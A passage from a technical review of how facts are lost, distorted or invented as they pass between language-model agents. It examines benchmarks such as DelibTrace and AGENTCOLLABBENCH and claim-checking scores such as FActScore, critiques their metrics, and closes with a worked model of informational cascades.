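The deciding agent can also receive a fact and fail to use it. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and a second agent needed one of them. When the final reader, Qwen3.5-27B, received the whole table in compressed form, it looked up the right answer in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it could reason for longer. Decider coverage was complete both times, so the three errors came from reading the table. Comparing the deciding agent with a copy of the same model that receives every fact directly helps distinguish such errors from missing information.

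A good decision does not always require every fact. In Han's puzzle, agents running Llama 3.1 8B copied clues into a shared table, and a final agent used the table to choose among 12 answers. When the table held an average of 36% of the decisive clues, it never narrowed the options to one, and accuracy was 26%. When it held 76%, it narrowed them to one in 94% of trials, and accuracy rose to 96%. Several clues eliminated the same options, so the group could lose some and still find the answer.

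### Three rounds of discussion in DelibTrace

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) introduces DelibTrace, which follows individual facts through a discussion. It uses 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles, each with a yes-or-no question. For the dilemmas, the question is "Is the author wrong?"

To prepare the cases, GPT-5 split each text into atomic facts, then merged duplicates and removed minor details. This left an average of 11.8 facts per dilemma and 15.8 per article. GPT-5 then labeled facts as critical if they could influence the answer to the question, which gave about eight critical facts per case.

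To check the labels, three people picked the critical fact from each of a set of pairs. Their choices matched GPT-5's label 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They agreed with each other less on this task (0.541) than when they judged which side a post took (0.947). Whether a fact is critical is thus partly a matter of opinion, so results for critical facts are best read alongside the results for all facts, which were lower throughout.

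GPT-5 then sorted the facts of each case into four overlapping sets of five or six. Each agent received one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, and wrote a post that mentioned every fact in the set. Over three rounds of discussion, the agents read one another's posts and rewrote their own.

Wan and colleagues ran every case in three *topologies*, or patterns of connection. In the fully connected network, each agent read the posts of all the others. In the binary tree, it read those of the agent above it and up to two below. In the chain, it read those of its neighbors on both sides, so facts could travel in either direction, unlike in the one-way chains of Zeng or of Ghafouri and Ferrara. After each round, GPT-5 checked the posts one at a time against the full list of facts and marked the facts that each post clearly supported.

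Before the discussion, the posts together contained nearly all the critical facts. The table shows the percentage that at least one agent still stated after the third round.

| Model | Dilemmas, fully connected | Dilemmas, tree | Dilemmas, chain | News, fully connected | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
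| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.9 |

The choice of model affected retention far more than the topology did. Fully connecting the agents raised GPT-4.1's retention by 5 to 11 points, but for Qwen and Gemini the topologies never differed by more than 3 points. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly. When Wan and colleagues asked each model for short descriptions of 100 news articles, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

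Groups that mixed the three models retained 59.8% of the critical facts on the news cases, compared with 35.7% for groups made up of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues suggest that diversity slows the loss, but the mixed groups did little better than the average of the three models' own scores in fully connected groups, which is about 56%.

Agents drop details whenever they rewrite a text, so some loss would occur even without discussion. To measure this loss, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their own posts three times without seeing any others. On the news cases, these agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in a fully connected discussion, so reading other agents' posts increased the loss.

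The comparison does not show why. Two possible causes are pressure to agree and lack of space, since a solitary agent needs to fit only about five facts into its paragraph, while an agent in a discussion must also respond to everyone else. In a further test, agents told to be stubborn held on to their opposing answers for longer but retained about as many facts as the others, which favors the second explanation. Giving agents a separate section for facts, with no length limit, would test that explanation more directly. Repeating the comparison with Gemini and Qwen would also help, because GPT-4.1's brevity may have widened the gap.

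### What DelibTrace's scores count

DelibTrace measures retention with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of items that two sets have in common by the number that appear in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The group score compares all the facts that the agents started with to all the facts that the grader found in their posts:

group score = J(B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_N, O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_N)

Every fact on the list belongs to at least one agent, and the grader can only choose facts from the list. The second set is therefore a subset of the first, and the index equals group retention as defined above. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of facts.

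The agent score has no such guarantee. It applies the index to each agent separately and takes the average:

agent score = (1/N) · [J(B₁, O₁) + … + J(B_N, O_N)]

Suppose an agent starts with four facts, then restates all four and adds eight that it learned from others. The starting and final sets have four facts in common and twelve in total, so the agent scores 4/12, or 33%. A fair measure of loss would give it 100%, because it lost nothing.

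This matters because the prompt in the paper's appendix gives the grader the complete list of facts for the case, not only the agent's own. In a worked example there, an agent with six facts ends the discussion stating two of them, plus one it picked up from others, and scores 2/7, or 28.6%. If it had learned nothing, it would have scored 2/6, or 33.3%.

The distortion can be large. On the news cases, an agent starts with about 5.1 of 15.8 facts, so one that learned every fact and forgot none would score about 0.32. After three fully connected rounds, Qwen's agents scored 0.296. They had not learned everything, since together they stated only 59% of the facts, but one can't tell this from the agent score alone. Wan and colleagues report that agent scores for critical facts fell by 60 to 85 points, and an unknown part of that fall reflects learning. Measuring holder retention and counting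 newly learned facts separately would avoid this problem.

Both scores also count a fact as lost when an agent leaves it out of a message, even though the agent may still have it in its context. DelibTrace asked agents for an updated view in "one coherent paragraph", although it also told them to keep their known facts as far as possible.

In DelibTrace, facts that no agent mentioned were usually lost. The appendix shows that from the first round of discussion onward, each agent received the question, its own previous post and the posts of the agents connected to it, but not its original list of facts. If no post mentioned a fact in one round, it was missing from every prompt in the next. The last round is an exception, because facts dropped there were still in the prompts from which the agents wrote their final posts. GPT-4.1's fully connected groups stated 43.5% of the critical news facts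 after round two and 32.2% after round three, and a direct question might have recovered the facts behind this 11-point drop.

In systems where agents keep their full history, an agent's failure to mention a fact is much weaker evidence that it has lost the fact. A researcher can then pause the discussion, copy each agent together with its context, ask the copy about every fact, and compare its answers with what the agent mentioned. The questions go to a copy because they could remind the original agent of facts it had stopped mentioning. If the copy can answer a question about an unmentioned fact, the agent still has that fact.

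A researcher needs a record of an agent's input to show that a fact never reached that agent. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, points out that a public transcript does not show what a particular agent received, and that a missing record is not evidence that nothing was sent.

### Following a tracer through the network

A simpler way to follow a fact is to attach a *tracer*, an unusual string of characters that a program can search for. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, May 2026) uses tracers in 232 software and data-engineering tasks, as part of a larger benchmark that also tests how planted falsehoods spread. One agent at the start of the network receives the tracer in its instructions, typically a string like DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, and the others need to pass it on word for word.

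The score measures how far the tracer travels. Agents that receive no messages from others form layer 0, and every other agent sits one layer below the lowest agent that sends to it. Then

depth score = (deepest layer whose output contains the tracer) / (deepest layer in the network)

In a chain of five agents, the layers run from 0 to 4, so a tracer that gets only as far as the third agent, in layer 2, scores 2/4, or 50%. The score depends only on how far the tracer travels, not on how many agents retain it. In a branching tree, the score is 100% if a single agent in the last layer has the tracer, even if every other branch has lost it.

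Mazumder and colleagues tested four small or inexpensive models in five topologies. In a converging network, several branches feed into one agent. The "custom" networks contain loops or extra links. The table gives average depth scores in percent, and the last column gives the share of variation in each model's scores that topology explained.

| Model | Chain | Branching tree | Converging | Fully connected | Custom | All tasks | Explained by topology |
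|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 100 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 100 | 96.2 | 84.5 | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 100 | 96.2 | 80.3 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 20.7 | 100 | 90.4 | 62.6 | 40% |

There are two reasons to be cautious about the range of 7% to 40%. Topology explained the least for the best model, which scored near the maximum almost everywhere and so had little room to vary. A stronger model might show an even smaller effect. Much of the variation also comes from the fully connected networks, where the depth score is hard to interpret. Every agent there receives messages from all the others, so none qualifies for layer 0 and the rule for assigning layers has no starting point. All four models scored exactly 100% in these networks, including Llama, which averaged less than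 half that in chains. Mazumder and colleagues attribute this to direct contact between the agents, but the scores may partly reflect how the scoring program handles such networks.

Comparing only chains and converging networks leaves less evidence. For GPT 4.1 mini, the 26-point gap just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058 after correction for multiple comparisons). The depth score also works differently for the two shapes. A tracer that gets partway along a long chain earns partial credit, but if three agents report to a fourth, the network has only two layers, and a tracer that fails to reach the fourth agent scores zero.

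Counting losses at each handoff avoids this problem. Mazumder and colleagues took every handoff in which the sender's output contained the tracer and checked whether the receiver's output did too. GPT 4.1 mini dropped the tracer in 33% of handoffs in converging networks and 16% in chains. The corresponding rates were 27% and 8% for Gemini, 16% and 3% for Qwen, and 65% and 40% for Llama.

In 90 runs across the four models, the tracer failed to reach the end of a converging network. The saved messages show that in 47 of these runs, the merging agent left out the tracer even though at least one incoming branch contained it. In one of them, an agent passed on a tracer labeled as a critical security constraint, which required all software images to come from an approved private registry. The merging agent then wrote a complete deployment file without that requirement.

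In another 22 runs, no branch delivered the tracer to the merging agent, and in 21 of these the first agent had never included it in a message. Almost a quarter of the failures therefore happened before the first handoff, and a different topology might not have prevented them. In the remaining 21 runs, the merging agent kept the tracer but a later agent dropped it.

Merging may not be the cause of the extra loss, because the tasks differed as well as the networks. Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for one topology, reasoning that developers choose a structure to suit the work, and tasks that call for merging may contain more competing requirements. DelibTrace ran the same cases through every topology, and topology made little difference for two of its three models. However, its agents could read and repeat one another's facts over several rounds, whereas a tracer in a converging network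 often has only one route and one chance to be passed on by the merging agent. To isolate the effect of merging, a researcher could give an agent the same material once as a single message and once as several messages from different senders.

More connections do not always improve shared knowledge. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, where some of the shared information was false, Wan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o agents arranged in a chain and in a tree. On one set of medical cases, the final records scored 34.1% in the chain and 32.8% in the tree, compared with 27.3% in the standard arrangement. The score rewards leaving out false facts as well as keeping true ones, so an arrangement that transmits less may score higher.

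### What an exact-match tracer can't show

A tracer search has the same weaknesses as string recall. For example, the tracer DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS stood for a rule to keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The search would not count an agent that wrote "delete raw data after 97 days", but it would count one that copied the tracer into a heading and then set a limit of 30 days.

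Mazumder and colleagues looked for paraphrases in the 47 cases where a merging agent dropped the tracer. They found no word of the tracer in any output and concluded that the information had disappeared. But their check looked for the words of the identifier, and a good paraphrase of the rule need not contain any of them. Their two published examples are more convincing because they describe what the merging agents wrote, and the rules are missing from it.

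Tracers also may not spread the way ordinary facts do. Agents might copy a conspicuous code more carefully than a sentence about a reviewer's doubts, or discard it as clutter. A researcher can measure this by planting each rule with a code in one run and in plain words in another, then asking every agent the same question about the rule. If the code survives but the answer is wrong, the agents have passed on the code without the content of the rule.

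## Checking agents' claims against a reference corpus

Recall of planted facts measures how many survive a chain of agents, but not what the agents add. A message that keeps all twelve facts of a brief still scores 100% if the agents invented ten more. To catch the inventions, a researcher has to check each claim in the message against a trusted text.

A program, usually a language model, splits the message into atomic claims and searches the reference for passages that bear on each one. A grader then labels the claim *supported* if the passages state or clearly imply it, *contradicted* if they rule it out, and *not covered* if they do neither. If a message has T claims, and S, C and N are the numbers with each label, the researcher reports three shares at every hop:

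supported share = S / T

contradicted share = C / T

not-covered share = N / T

Each claim has to make sense on its own. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "He served as its CEO", which nobody can check until names replace the pronouns. The splitter must also keep hedges, because if "may be the cause" becomes "is the cause", the grader checks a claim the agent didn't make. The grader should accept simple arithmetic, so a brief that gives 14 of 120 tested homes supports an agent's claim of "nearly 12% of tested homes".

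Suppose an agent relays the water brief as follows: "Lead exceeded the legal limit in 14 of the 120 homes tested. The tested homes were all built before 1970. All five reviewers recommend replacing the pipes. The work would take two years." Suppose also that the laboratory had miscounted, and that its corrected results, which list a lead level for each home, show 30 homes over the limit.

| Claim | Against the brief | Against the corrected laboratory results |
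|---|---|---|
| 14 of 120 homes exceeded the limit | Supported | Contradicted |
| All tested homes date from before 1970 | Supported | Not covered |
| All five reviewers recommend replacing the pipes | Contradicted | Not covered |
| The work would take two years | Not covered | Not covered |

The agent accurately relayed the count of 14 from a brief that was wrong, so the brief supports the claim but the laboratory results contradict it. The claim about all five reviewers is the agent's own mistake, and a researcher can detect it only by checking the brief. The share of supported claims is 50% when checked against the brief and zero when checked against the laboratory results, so the figure means little unless the researcher names the reference.

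### FActScore and its successors

The method in its current form comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators to split the biographies into atomic facts and check each fact against English Wikipedia. For a response y with a set of facts A, the score is

f(y) = (facts in A that the reference supports) / |A|

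averaged over all the responses in which the system didn't decline to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Labeling whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, with an error rate below 2%.

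The definition assumes that whether the reference supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Biographies meet them fairly well, but agents' working messages often don't. For example, a deadline and a ban on touching the live database each count as one fact, although losing the ban could be far worse.

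FActScore also measures precision but not recall, so a one-line message can score 100%. Later scores for open-ended text add a rough measure of recall, min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims in the text and K is the number a good answer should contain. A researcher studying a relay doesn't need to guess K, because they can list the expected claims from the source.

Later tools changed most of the steps. SAFE replaces Wikipedia with web searches, rewrites vague references and removes irrelevant claims. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle and interprets them using the surrounding sentences. VeriFastScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass of a small model, while FaStFact retrieves longer stretches of documents instead of search snippets. *EAVer* (2026) uses an agent for the whole process instead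 of a fixed series of steps.

The scores still depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five training methods meant to make models more factual. Changing the source of evidence, the value of K or the judging model affected the results more than any of the training methods. The splitter, the reference and the grader should therefore stay the same from the first hop to the last. In the same study, removing claims irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, because those claims had inflated the scores. An agent that pads its messages with safe, obvious statements would likewise appear to improve the chain.

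For chains, the most useful advance is tracing an unsupported claim to the step that introduced it. Metropolitansky and Larson's VeriTrail starts with a claim in the final output and looks for evidence in the texts that the last step used, then in the sources of those texts, and so on back to the original documents. If a second-layer summary supports the claim but the texts it summarizes don't, the error probably entered in the second layer. Working backward also avoids comparing the claim with every intermediate text, and one of their systems had produced over 100,000 of them.

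VeriTrail, running on GPT-4o, caught 71% of the unsupported claims in a set of 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and about three-quarters of its flags were correct. When set to mark a claim as unsupported after one failed check, it caught 87%, but most of its flags were wrong. GPT-4.1 Mini, which received each whole book at once, caught only 18%.

*EAVer* calls the share of unsupported claims that a checker wrongly passes the *false support rate*. For GPT-4.1 Mini on the book summaries it was 82%. Such a checker can hide most of a chain's decay. If p is the true supported share, r the share of supported claims that the checker recognizes and f its false support rate, then

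measured supported share = r·p + f·(1 − p)

GPT-4.1 Mini recognized 98.7% of the supported claims. With its error rates, if the actual share of supported claims fell from 90% to 70%, the measured share would fall from 97% to 94%.

### Why "not covered" must not count as false

Many checkers don't distinguish claims that the source contradicts from claims that it never addresses. VeriTrail labels both "Not Fully Supported", and *EAVer* sorts claims only into supported and unsupported.

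FActScore's results show how much this matters. PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, so 28.5% of its facts counted against it. About 16 of those percentage points were facts irrelevant to the person, and only 12 were facts that annotators had labeled unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. If the sample is representative, Wikipedia directly contradicted only about 5% of PerplexityAI's claims. In seven other cases the annotators had judged from the whole article, often because it didn't mention the fact. One claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which could well be true even though the article doesn't mention it.

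Merging the labels can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two chains each end with a message of 20 claims:

| | Supported | Contradicted | Not covered | Score if "not covered" counts as false | Score if "not covered" is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 12 | 2 | 6 | 60% | 86% |
| Chain B | 13 | 5 | 2 | 65% | 72% |

Chain B wins by one rule and chain A by the other. Leaving out the uncovered claims isn't neutral either, since it assumes that they are true as often as the rest. If the reference and the labels are correct, all we know is that

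supported share ≤ share of true claims ≤ 1 − contradicted share

which gives 60% to 90% for chain A and 65% to 75% for chain B. The evidence doesn't show which is more accurate.

When a reference document is complete, leaving something out can contradict a claim. For example, a full cast list that omits an actor contradicts the claim that the actor appeared in the film. The researcher should decide in advance which documents are complete in this sense, and label a claim "contradicted" when one of them rules it out. When the reference is the agents' own source, the label "not covered" means that an agent added something. The addition may break an instruction to add nothing, but it could still be true.

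### Four possible references

| Reference | Coverage | Staleness | Its own errors | Text written by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Everything the agents received and nothing else | No effect on faithfulness | Count as supported | None, if the researcher stores a copy before the run |
| Dated encyclopedia snapshot | Broad, but thin on local or obscure matters | Grows from the date of the snapshot | Uncommon in well-kept articles | Little, if the snapshot predates widespread AI writing |
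| Search results | Broadest | Low, but results differ between runs | Vary from page to page | Likely, and hard to spot |
| Append-only ledger | Whatever the system recorded | Old entries remain beside new ones | Remain on record | Likely, unless each entry names its writer |

An encyclopedia wouldn't cover the town's pipes, and its coverage of the subjects it does include is uneven. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Much of that drop presumably came from the model making more errors about obscure people, but shorter articles also leave out more true claims, and a score that only labels claims as supported or unsupported can't separate these causes. Wikipedia's own errors matter less. In one of the 30 cases, an article's table listed a single award for a film while its text mentioned several. An older snapshot of Wikipedia contains less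 AI-written text but misses more recent events.

Web searches carry a danger that the other outside references mostly avoid. If an agent publishes a false figure, a later search may find that page and count the figure as supported. A researcher can reduce the risk by excluding pages published after the run began and saving copies of the rest, which also lets others repeat the check. (Search results have a separate use as a baseline for the diversity of claims.)

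Checking each claim against both the source and an independent reference is more informative than checking it against only one. A claim that the source supports and the reference contradicts is an inherited error. If the source contradicts the claim and the reference supports it, that suggests an agent corrected the source. A claim that both contradict is probably a new mistake.

### A ledger of original records

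Agents that work for weeks may have no single source to check against, because new observations keep arriving and the agents keep rewriting their memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a memory that the agent can edit alongside a log of raw observations to which it can only add. The system periodically compares the memory with the log and repairs the memory. In the paper's example, a user says "I like mild spicy food", and repeated summaries turn this into "loves very spicy food", a change that could be caught by checking the original sentence in the log.

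Lam and colleagues also bound the total error. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, T rewrites could add up to T·ε. If the system repairs its memory after every N rewrites, errors build up over at most N rewrites, so the total stays below about N·ε plus any error the repair leaves behind. With 1,000 rewrites and a repair every 50, the limit is about 20 times lower.

The argument assumes that the repair works, and making it work is the hard part. A memory may differ from an old record because a summary distorted it or because the user has since moved house, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing the two cases is an open problem. They also suggest measuring drift by the cosine similarity between memory and log. Such scores registered reversed instructions poorly in Frias's tests, so changing "mild" to "very" could have little effect on the number. Checking claims one by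 one would be safer. The design is a proposal, and its predictions have not yet been tested.

Related experiments suggest that original records are worth keeping. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), an agent with a memory of only 200 characters learned of one purchase at each hop and had to give the running total. The researchers added $7 to the first subtotal. An agent that inherits only the total cannot find this error, but one that inherits the list of purchases can add them up again, as long as the list fits in memory. When the researchers planted no error, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no wrong totals in runs of up to eight hops, so the repetition itself did not cause the mistakes.

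*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) linked the lessons that agents had drawn from past tasks to full records of those tasks. Agents did better with the links than with the same lessons alone. A link lets an agent check a lesson but doesn't guarantee that the lesson is right. *Memory Tax* (2026) measures the loss from using memory entries in place of original records by asking the same questions once with the relevant records and once with the entries made from them. The loss was smaller when agents received the right entries directly, so part of it arose after the system had built its memory.

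A ledger can also preserve fabrications if it records agents' messages as observations. A made-up contact list like the one in the AI Village would then count as an original record. Each entry therefore needs a date and an author, and the evaluator should treat agents' entries as claims to check, not as evidence.

### A hundred round trips through another language

Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore with the original text as the reference, so the score measures faithfulness to that text rather than truth. They took 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024) and had a model translate each passage out of English and back 100 times. The other language was French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai. Each chain used either Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B for every translation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the claims.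 They instructed the models to preserve all of the meaning, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents were allowed to leave things out.

The supported share and five measures of textual similarity fell in every language. The table gives the average slope of the supported share for the news articles.

| Model | French | German | Dutch | Vietnamese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.018 |
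| Mistral 7B | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.038 |

These slopes can be used to rank the languages, but they can't be average losses per round trip. A share that starts at 1 can't fall by more than 0.01 per round on average over 100 rounds, and several of the slopes are steeper than that. Mohamed and colleagues link the faster losses to non-Latin scripts, and also suggest that the amount of each language in the models' training data matters. The second explanation fits the results better, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet but did much worse than French.

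The share of claims that the original supports is easier to interpret. In the hardest version, Llama and Mistral took turns at random, and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original supported 5.4% of the claims. After 100 rounds it supported 4%, so nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds. Two simpler mixtures of languages and models also ended at 4%.

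Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news articles into French and back at five temperatures. Higher temperatures lost more information, as in an article about fines that UEFA, European football's governing body, had imposed on two national associations after crowds booed the anthems. At a temperature near zero, the hundredth version still reported this. At 0.75, the anthems themselves "were deemed offensive". At 1, the associations had been sanctioned over unspecified "incidents" before the match.

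A claim check would flag the offensive anthems but pass the "incidents", because a vague statement is easy to support. The share of supported claims can therefore rise as a message loses content, so recall needs to be measured as well.

The strictest prompt forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail, and it preserved the most. The temperature test used only French, which caused the least degradation of the six languages, so a low temperature might not prevent serious degradation in a chain that runs through Thai. All the models are small and date from 2023 or 2024.

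### Seven hundred chains of people and models

In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) built 700 chains of summaries from more than 200 paragraphs of news, medicine, law, science and Wikipedia. Each participant, human or model, saw only the previous summary and wrote a new one of 50 to 60 words. The all-human and all-model chains had five steps. The mixed chains had only two, one summary by a person and one by a model, although the paper describes all the chains as having five steps.

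Acharjee and colleagues propose three measures. For an original S₀ and later versions S₁, S₂ and so on, they are

IDR = average over hops of [1 − BERTScore(Sₕ₋₁, Sₕ)]

MPE = average over hops of [−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ]

CHPI = average over hops of [1 − P(S₀ entails Sₕ)]

The Information Degradation Rate (IDR) is the average change between neighboring versions, measured with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings. Meaning Preservation Entropy (MPE) is meant to capture uncertainty about the original facts, where pᵢ is the probability that fact i survives. The Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index (CHPI) uses a model to estimate whether the original *entails* each version, meaning that the version must be true if the original is.

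| Chain | Steps | IDR | MPE | CHPI | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 0.243 | 0.066 | 0.543 | 0.457 |
| LLaMA3 | 5 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0.266 | 0.735 |
| Mistral-Saba | 5 | 0.113 | 0.092 | 0.297 | 0.703 |
| Compound Beta | 5 | 0.206 | 0.031 | 0.178 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 0.184 | 0.053 | 0.337 | 0.663 |
| GEMMA | 5 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Person, then LLaMA3 | 2 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 0.198 | 0.802 |
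| LLaMA3, then person | 2 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.181 | 0.819 |

None of the three is a good replacement for labeled claims. IDR compares only neighboring outputs, so it can miss gradual drift from the source, and it penalizes an agent that corrects an earlier mistake. Compound Beta changed its text more per hop than any other model but stayed the most faithful to the original.

MPE has a more serious flaw, because p log p approaches zero whether a fact is almost certain to survive or almost certain to be lost. In the paper's worked example, two facts have survival probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92 after one hop and 0.60 and 0.30 after the next, which gives an MPE of 0.397. If the second hop had destroyed both facts, the MPE would have improved to 0.063.

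CHPI is a reasonable measure of unsupported content, but in every row it equals one minus the entailment score, apart from rounding, so it adds no information. It also doesn't measure propagation, because one falsehood that persists for five hops can produce the same value as five falsehoods that each last one hop. A researcher has to follow individual claims to tell these cases apart.

Acharjee and colleagues tested whether BERTScore depends on its embedding model. Replacing that model gave scores that correlated with the originals at 0.90 and 0.82. This shows consistency between embedding models, but nobody compared the three measures with human judgments of what had been lost.

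In the paper's clearest result, five people in a row strayed further from the original than five calls to any of the models. The paper nevertheless concludes that model-only chains drifted most, which its own figures contradict. Its claim that mixed chains beat all the others is also weak. Mixed chains had three fewer chances to lose information, and Compound Beta still scored slightly higher than they did on entailment after five steps.

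The evidence that a model can repair a human summary is no stronger. Entailment was higher when the person came last, but BERTScore was higher when the model did. A test of repair would compare the same summary before and after the model's edit.

### Does drift cause errors?

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 sequences of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and every earlier answer, and wrote an improved answer. A "hallucination score" from 0 to 1 combined each claim's similarity to a set of reference facts with a language model's judgment. In the three-agent sequences, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

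The falling score doesn't show that errors were disappearing, partly because the main runs always used the models in the same order. The reported averages match only if GPT-5.3 went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the score could have improved because the model changed. In a further test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 in last place and 0.42 in first, which suggests that a little over half of the drop came from seeing earlier answers and the rest from switching models.

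The score also treats claims that the reference facts don't cover as false. A claim without a close match gets a high hallucination score, or the maximum under one of the paper's formulas. A cautious answer that omits true but unlisted details will therefore look more reliable. This may explain why the model orders with the lowest hallucination scores also had the lowest factual accuracy, and why LLaMA-3-70B, a 2024 model, appeared the most reliable of the three.

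Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one answer to the next, which is more informative. They classed 35% of the transitions as corrections and 7% as errors that got worse. In another 15%, the next agent deleted a claim or spoiled a correct one. Deleting unsupported claims improves an average without correcting anything. If four of ten claims are unsupported and an agent deletes two of those four, the unsupported share drops from 40% to 25%.

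Answers that drifted further from the original question had higher hallucination scores, and Jamshidi and colleagues call drift "a major driver" of hallucination. But they only observed drift and never changed it, so other explanations remain open. An invented claim can itself pull an answer off course, in which case the error causes the drift. The topic could affect both, since answers about DNA scored low on each measure. (The link is loose, however. Answers about black holes had the highest hallucination score but slightly less drift than average.)

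The measurement itself may also produce part of the association. When an answer shifts to a related subject, it moves away from the reference facts, so its hallucination score rises even if every sentence is true.

An experiment could settle whether drift causes errors by changing drift directly. The researcher would take one answer and write two versions with equally many true and false claims, one that stays on the question and one that wanders from it. The same model would then continue from each version, and a grader would count the new claims that the corpus contradicts. If drift causes errors, the model should make more of these claims when it continues from the wandering version.

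In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted false facts at the first stage of a chain. Later agents turned the false numbers into calculated figures, then into prose, and finally into approved conclusions, and the errors became harder to detect at each stage. A researcher who checks only the last message may therefore find a conclusion that the reference corpus neither supports nor contradicts, although a check at the first stage would have exposed the false number behind it.

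## Telling an information cascade from well-founded agreement

The number of agents that accept a conclusion doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If ten agents agree, they may have examined ten separate pieces of evidence, or nine of them may have copied the first. The final votes are the same in both cases, so when a reference corpus doesn't cover the conclusion, a researcher has to find out how the agents reached it.

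### How a cascade starts

Suppose the lead in a town's water comes from either the pipes or the treatment plant, and both are equally likely at the start. Eleven agents each receive the result of a different test, which points to the true source 70% of the time. The agents name a source one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the other agents' test results. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test.

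The first agent follows its test. So does the second, because a test that contradicts the first agent's choice leaves the evidence balanced. If both choose the pipes, the third agent can infer that two tests point to the pipes. It then chooses the pipes whatever its own test shows, because a test pointing to the plant would still leave the pipes ahead by two to one. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's choice, so it faces the same decision and also chooses the pipes, as does every later agent. If the first two agents disagree, their tests cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

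Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define an agent as being in a cascade if its action doesn't depend on its private evidence, so its choice gives later agents no new information. This can happen even when every agent makes the best use of what it sees and none is eager to conform. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model, also in 1992.

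To find how often the cascade is wrong, take the agents two at a time. Both tests in a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases the pair splits, and the next pair starts afresh. So

P(wrong cascade) = 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.155

The general formula in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives the same value. If the eleven agents voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only when five or fewer tests were right:

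P(wrong majority) = Σ C(11, i) · 0.7^i · 0.3^(11−i), for i from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.078

The cascade is wrong about twice as often as an independent majority, and the gap grows with more agents because only the majority becomes more accurate. With 25 agents, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time, while the cascade would still be wrong 15.5% of the time.

The strength of the evidence behind a unanimous vote therefore depends on how the agents voted. If eleven agents voted independently and all chose the pipes, the odds in favor of the pipes would be about 11,000 to 1. If they voted in turn, the same result would reflect only the first two tests, and the odds would be a little over 5 to 1.

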